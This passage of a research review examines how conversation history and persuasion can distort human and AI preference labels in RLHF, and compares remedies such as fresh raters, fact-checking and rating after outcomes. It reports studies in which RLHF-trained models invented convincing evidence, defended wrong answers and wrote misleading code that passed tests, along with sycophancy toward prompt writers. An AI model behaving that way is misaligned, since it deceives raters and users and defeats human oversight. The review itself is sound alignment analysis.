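| Reading, reward model trained on Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
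| Programming, passing two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three settings, but the models' answers were hardly more accurate. After training, the models invented more convincing evidence and defended wrong answers more consistently. Their faulty programs were harder to read and tended to pass the tests people wrote, so people who tried to check the code could still accept it.

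Later work casts doubt on how the models came to do this. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that it left the stories out of the reward models' input in the reading task. The reward models could therefore reward arguments that sounded right, but could not distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The code also shortened the stories given to the model in training so much that GPT-4o judged about 86 to 88 per cent of the questions unanswerable.

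Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with Arena votes, giving both models the full stories. They also used a newer language model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent. When they shortened the stories again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. The full stories therefore explain most of the gain in accuracy, while the newer model or the reasoning step may explain why the decline disappeared.

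They retested one of the three settings and did not repeat the study with people. In the programming task, the program had cut off about a third of the problem descriptions, which is a milder fault. Wen's team told them it had deliberately limited the reward models, because human raters often can't check long texts either.

The measurements of human raters still stand, so a model's single replies can become more misleading to raters who have only a few minutes. But the criticism weakens the claim that standard RLHF produces such models by default. It also suggests why some labels are dangerous. A reward model that is not given the story, much like the saver who does not know the tax rule, cannot tell a correct answer from a plausible one.

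### How the task shapes the label

Wu's March 2026 paper goes further and argues that a label always depends partly on how the developer obtained it. Like Ghafouri and colleagues, Wu holds that people often construct preferences on the spot, and calls this the preference construction problem. Participants in the swapping experiment agreed with the existing labels in Anthropic's dataset on only 56.1 per cent of comparisons, although ordinary differences in taste would also lower agreement.

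If Wu is right, context can distort even a single-response label. The distortion matters most when the two replies are close in quality. When Wu corrupted 30 per cent of the labels, choosing the pairs with the clearest difference left the reward signal largely intact, while choosing the closest pairs nearly destroyed it. A modest false belief can also reverse a choice between close replies, so influence from a conversation could do more damage than the same number of random errors.

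Wu suggests asking raters how confident they are, checking whether their choices are consistent, or having them commit to criteria before they choose. The paper doesn't test these ideas, and criteria can have drawbacks. In *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), practising lawyers judged legal documents that a model had written at three intended levels of quality. Their judgements matched the intended order 67 per cent of the time when they compared two documents, but only 54 per cent when they scored documents against detailed checklists, and scoring took more than twice as long. The checklists came from other lawyers, so criteria that raters choose themselves might work better.

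### What a conversation adds

Follow-up questions can expose an error that a rater would otherwise miss. If the saver asks in the second turn whether any tax applies, the model may retract its false answer or contradict it while explaining. Most of the judges who reached wrong verdicts in Khan and colleagues' consultancies needed to ask better questions, and with a single reply they could not have asked any.

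People may also need several turns to work out what they want, as when the saver realises that retiring on time matters more to her than clearing her debts quickly. A label on the replies to her first question would reward the one that best supported quick repayment, an aim she later drops.

Developers also need labels from later turns because users have long conversations. An assistant has to remember earlier details, notice when a request has changed and correct its own mistakes, and a dataset of opening replies contains no examples of a good retraction. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* found that assistants tend to build on an early wrong guess. Training only on opening replies could make their first answers look better without fixing this problem.

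### Should the person who writes the prompt label the replies?

Sycophancy is the reason for asking this question, which Lambert traces to John Schulman. A prompt often reveals what its writer believes or hopes, and the writer may prefer a reply that agrees. For example, the saver's first message makes it fairly clear that she wants a yes.

Lambert argues that multi-turn collection isn't really workable if the writer can't label the replies, because the conversation has to continue in real time. In per-turn comparison, the next message depends on which reply was better, so a second person would have to be waiting to label the replies at every turn.

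A developer could have the writer steer the conversation and a second rater label the replies. The writer would choose a reply so that the conversation could go on, and the program would save both options for the second rater to compare later. Only the second rater's choices would go into training. In Anthropic's early project, this would have added about four judgements per conversation. The writer's choices would still affect which replies the second rater saw.

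### Fresh raters and hidden histories

Having a fresh rater label the final turn would block premise 3 if taking part in the conversation is what distorts the label. She has not planned around the false tax rule or chosen any earlier replies, but she still reads the rule in the transcript. In Khan and colleagues' consultancies, judges who only read did not do significantly better than judges who took part. NVIDIA used outside readers for HelpSteer3 but did not test whether participants would have chosen differently. With a fresh rater, the developer also has to pay for extra reading and loses whatever the participant knew but did not write down.

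Hiding the history would remove more of its influence, but it would also remove information that raters need. Siro, Aliannejadi and de Rijke (2024), in *Context Does Matter*, took replies from 40 conversations in which one person recommended films to another, and varied how much of the conversation outside readers saw. Readers without the history judged the replies more favourably, apparently because they had no evidence against the replies. The table shows how well the readers agreed, measured by Cohen's kappa, where 1 means perfect agreement.

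| What readers saw | Agreement on relevance | Agreement on usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Current turn only | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| Current turn and part of the history | 0.61 | 0.68 |
| Current turn and full history | 0.70 | 0.56 |
| Current turn and the user's first request | 0.75 | 0.71 |

Comparing labels collected with and without the conversation history is a poor test of influence by itself. Usefulness labels from the two conditions matched only 14.63 per cent of the time, compared with about a third for random answers on the three-point scale. Missing information evidently changed the ratings a great deal. To detect influence, a developer would have to check whether seeing the history moved raters towards replies that repeated errors in the history.

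Showing the first request looks more promising. A fresh rater would learn that the saver wants to pay off loans with retirement money, but would not read that withdrawals are penalty-free. This could block premise 3 without leaving the rater to guess what the conversation is about. But Siro and colleagues had no ratings from the people who took part, so they measured agreement, not accuracy. People looking for a film also tend to want the same thing throughout a conversation, whereas the saver's aims may change.

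### Checking facts before judging

Fact-checking also undermines premise 3, because a rater who looks up the tax rule before choosing can discard the false belief. Unlike changing the rater, it helps even when the persuasion comes from a single reply. It takes time and sometimes requires an expert.

Showing raters the source text may not be enough for them to catch errors. In Wen and colleagues' study, readers had the story available and used their full three minutes, yet accepted most of the trained models' wrong answers. The programmers spent slightly longer on the trained models' code and ran slightly more tests, but still made more mistakes in judging it. Raters need enough time, and developers should vary the checks so that a model can't learn to pass them without doing the task.

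Adding an argument for the other side is easier, but a weak substitute for evidence. When Palta and colleagues showed people arguments for and against each answer, correct answers scored about 1.0 point higher than wrong ones on the social questions and 1.5 points higher on the general ones, compared with 1.8 and 1.9 without arguments. The opposing arguments made people less able to tell correct answers from wrong ones rather than cancelling out. Debates worked better in Khan and colleagues' experiments, where judges could rely on verified quotations.

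### Rating later, or after seeing the outcome

Waiting before collecting a label might weaken premise 3, since the conversational advantage in the British experiments had almost vanished after a month. But a rater may also forget useful details, and people change their choices for many other reasons. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged replies to questions from their own ChatGPT histories and repeated 75 comparisons three days later. They preferred the same reply 68 per cent of the time overall, 74 per cent when they had first called it much better, and 59 per cent when they had called it slightly better.

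If a third of multi-turn labels changed after three days, a developer could not conclude that the conversation's influence had faded, because single-response labels might have changed as often. A study would need about 360 choices in each group to detect a rise in changed choices from 32 per cent without a conversation to 42 per cent with one, or more if each person made several choices.

Delaying the rating would have a clearer purpose if the rater were shown what happened. Someone who rates advice immediately has to predict its outcome, and the model can influence that prediction. Suppose the saver values clearing her loans at 1 and an unexpected tax bill at −3. If she thinks the chance of a bill is p, the plan is worth 1 − 3p to her. If she believes the false rule, p is 0 and the plan looks worth 1. With a simulator's estimate of 0.9, the plan would be worth −1.7. Even a poor simulator's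 estimate of 0.5 would bring it to −0.5, low enough to reject.

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) used this idea to train a shopping assistant. An AI model played the customer, bought a product and rated the advice either immediately or after learning whether the product met its requirements. The simulator's forecast does not depend on what the assistant told the customer, so the assistant gains nothing by distorting what it says. The resulting assistants were then used by 200 real people in a study.

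| | Assistant trained on immediate ratings | Assistant trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| People's immediate rating, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Their rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of their decision, from −1 to 1 | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, based on returned products | 64% | 23% |

People could not tell from the conversation which assistant served them better. With the first assistant, their immediate ratings had no significant correlation with the value of their decisions. Collecting ratings after the outcome can therefore prevent premise 3 from holding when an earlier statement has created a false expectation. It would do less to remove the effect of goodwill towards a friendly model, because the rater still remembers the conversation. The choices were also simple, with one requirement to meet and a clear result. Liang and colleagues accept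 that advice with long and complicated consequences would need a better simulation, and a retirement plan is advice of that kind.

Developers can also reward the outcome directly instead of the rater's approval. This blocks premise 4, because changing the rater's beliefs no longer raises the model's reward unless it improves the result. When Wen and colleagues trained models on correctness, the models became more accurate, and their remaining wrong answers misled people far less often. The approach works for programs and sums, where correctness is easy to measure. There is no agreed score for good advice on whether to retire early or pay off a loan, and a measure such as long-term satisfaction would depend on the rater's judgement again.

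### Assigning histories at random

Randomly assigning conversation histories to raters would measure the influence but not prevent it. Before comparing the same two replies, some raters would have a conversation containing the false tax rule and others a similar one without it. In the earlier numerical example, 67 per cent of raters who held the false belief chose the wrong schedule, compared with 31 per cent of those who did not hold it. The natural logarithm of the odds of that choice is 0.7 in the first group and −0.8 in the second. The difference of 1.5 is k, the strength of the belief in that model.

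A developer could run such an audit on a small part of the data to decide whether a more expensive remedy is worthwhile. The estimate would apply only to similar questions and histories, so the developer could not subtract 1.5 from every label. Raters would also have to discuss assigned questions, which may matter less to them than their own. No one appears to have published such an audit of human preference labels.

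### AI judges have histories too

In *AMEL* (short for "accumulated message effect on LLM judgments"), Temkit (2026) asked 12 AI models for yes-or-no verdicts on code, online comments and meals, and varied the history that came before each item. Items appeared either alone or after 5 to 50 others from the same field, whose verdicts were mostly "yes" or mostly "no". The study used 84,088 model calls, compared with 75,898 in an earlier dataset that covered 11 of the 12 models.

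Earlier verdicts shifted the probability of a "no" by about five percentage points on average, and they changed the model's usual verdict in 15 per cent of cases. The effect was about twice as large on items where the model had been uncertain, but it was no larger after 50 turns than after five. Temkit tested no histories shorter than five turns, so the effect could have reached its full size after one turn.

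The direction of the shift is less certain. Temkit reports that models moved towards the prevailing verdict, with a larger shift when that verdict was "no". But under the paper's own formula, the reported figure for mostly-"no" histories means models became less likely to answer "no". In a follow-up on code review, mostly-"yes" and mostly-"no" histories both made two small models more likely to answer "yes". In one of these models, the shift was larger after 50 turns than after five.

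These histories contained verdicts on other items, and nobody was trying to persuade the judge, so they are closer to a rater's morning of similar tasks than to the saver's conversation. Temkit recommends a fresh context for each item, which takes more computing but removes the earlier items. A developer can't clear a human rater's memory like this. But if an AI judge has to assess the last turn of a conversation, deleting the history creates the same problem that Siro and colleagues found with people.

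AI judges may also be easier to persuade within a single reply. In Palta and colleagues' study, arguments for wrong answers raised OpenAI models' ratings by 0.88 and 1.03 points, about twice as much as they raised people's. When Wu told AI judges that the other reply was much better and asked them to reconsider, the typical model switched its choice in 91 per cent of cases. Replacing human raters with AI judges therefore doesn't by itself make any of the premises false.

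### The remedies compared

| Remedy | Premise it blocks | Main cost | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh rater who reads the full conversation | 3, if taking part causes the distortion | Extra reading, and loss of the participant's knowledge | Khan and colleagues found no clear difference between questioning and reading |
| Fresh rater who sees the first request and the last turn | 3 | May miss a change in the person's aims | Siro and colleagues found high agreement but did not test accuracy |
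| Labels with and without the history | None, but can help to test 3 | Twice as many labels | Siro and colleagues found that missing information changes labels too |
| Checking facts before judging | 3, and also helps with single replies | Time and expertise | Mixed, with many errors under the time limits that Wen and colleagues set |
| Waiting before rating | 3, if the influence fades | Recalling raters, who may forget details | *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* gives only a baseline for changed choices |
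| Rating after seeing the outcome | 3, for false expectations | A realistic simulation or a long wait | Worked in Liang and colleagues' shopping study, with AI-generated training labels |
| Histories assigned at random | None, but tests 3 directly | Assigned questions and two versions of each history | Temkit tested AI judges, but no audit of human labels appears to exist |
| Rewarding outcomes instead of approval | 4 | Works only where developers can measure success | Made models more accurate and less misleading in Wen and colleagues' tasks |
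| Fresh context for each item, for AI judges | 3, for influence from earlier items | More computing | Removes the earlier items by design |
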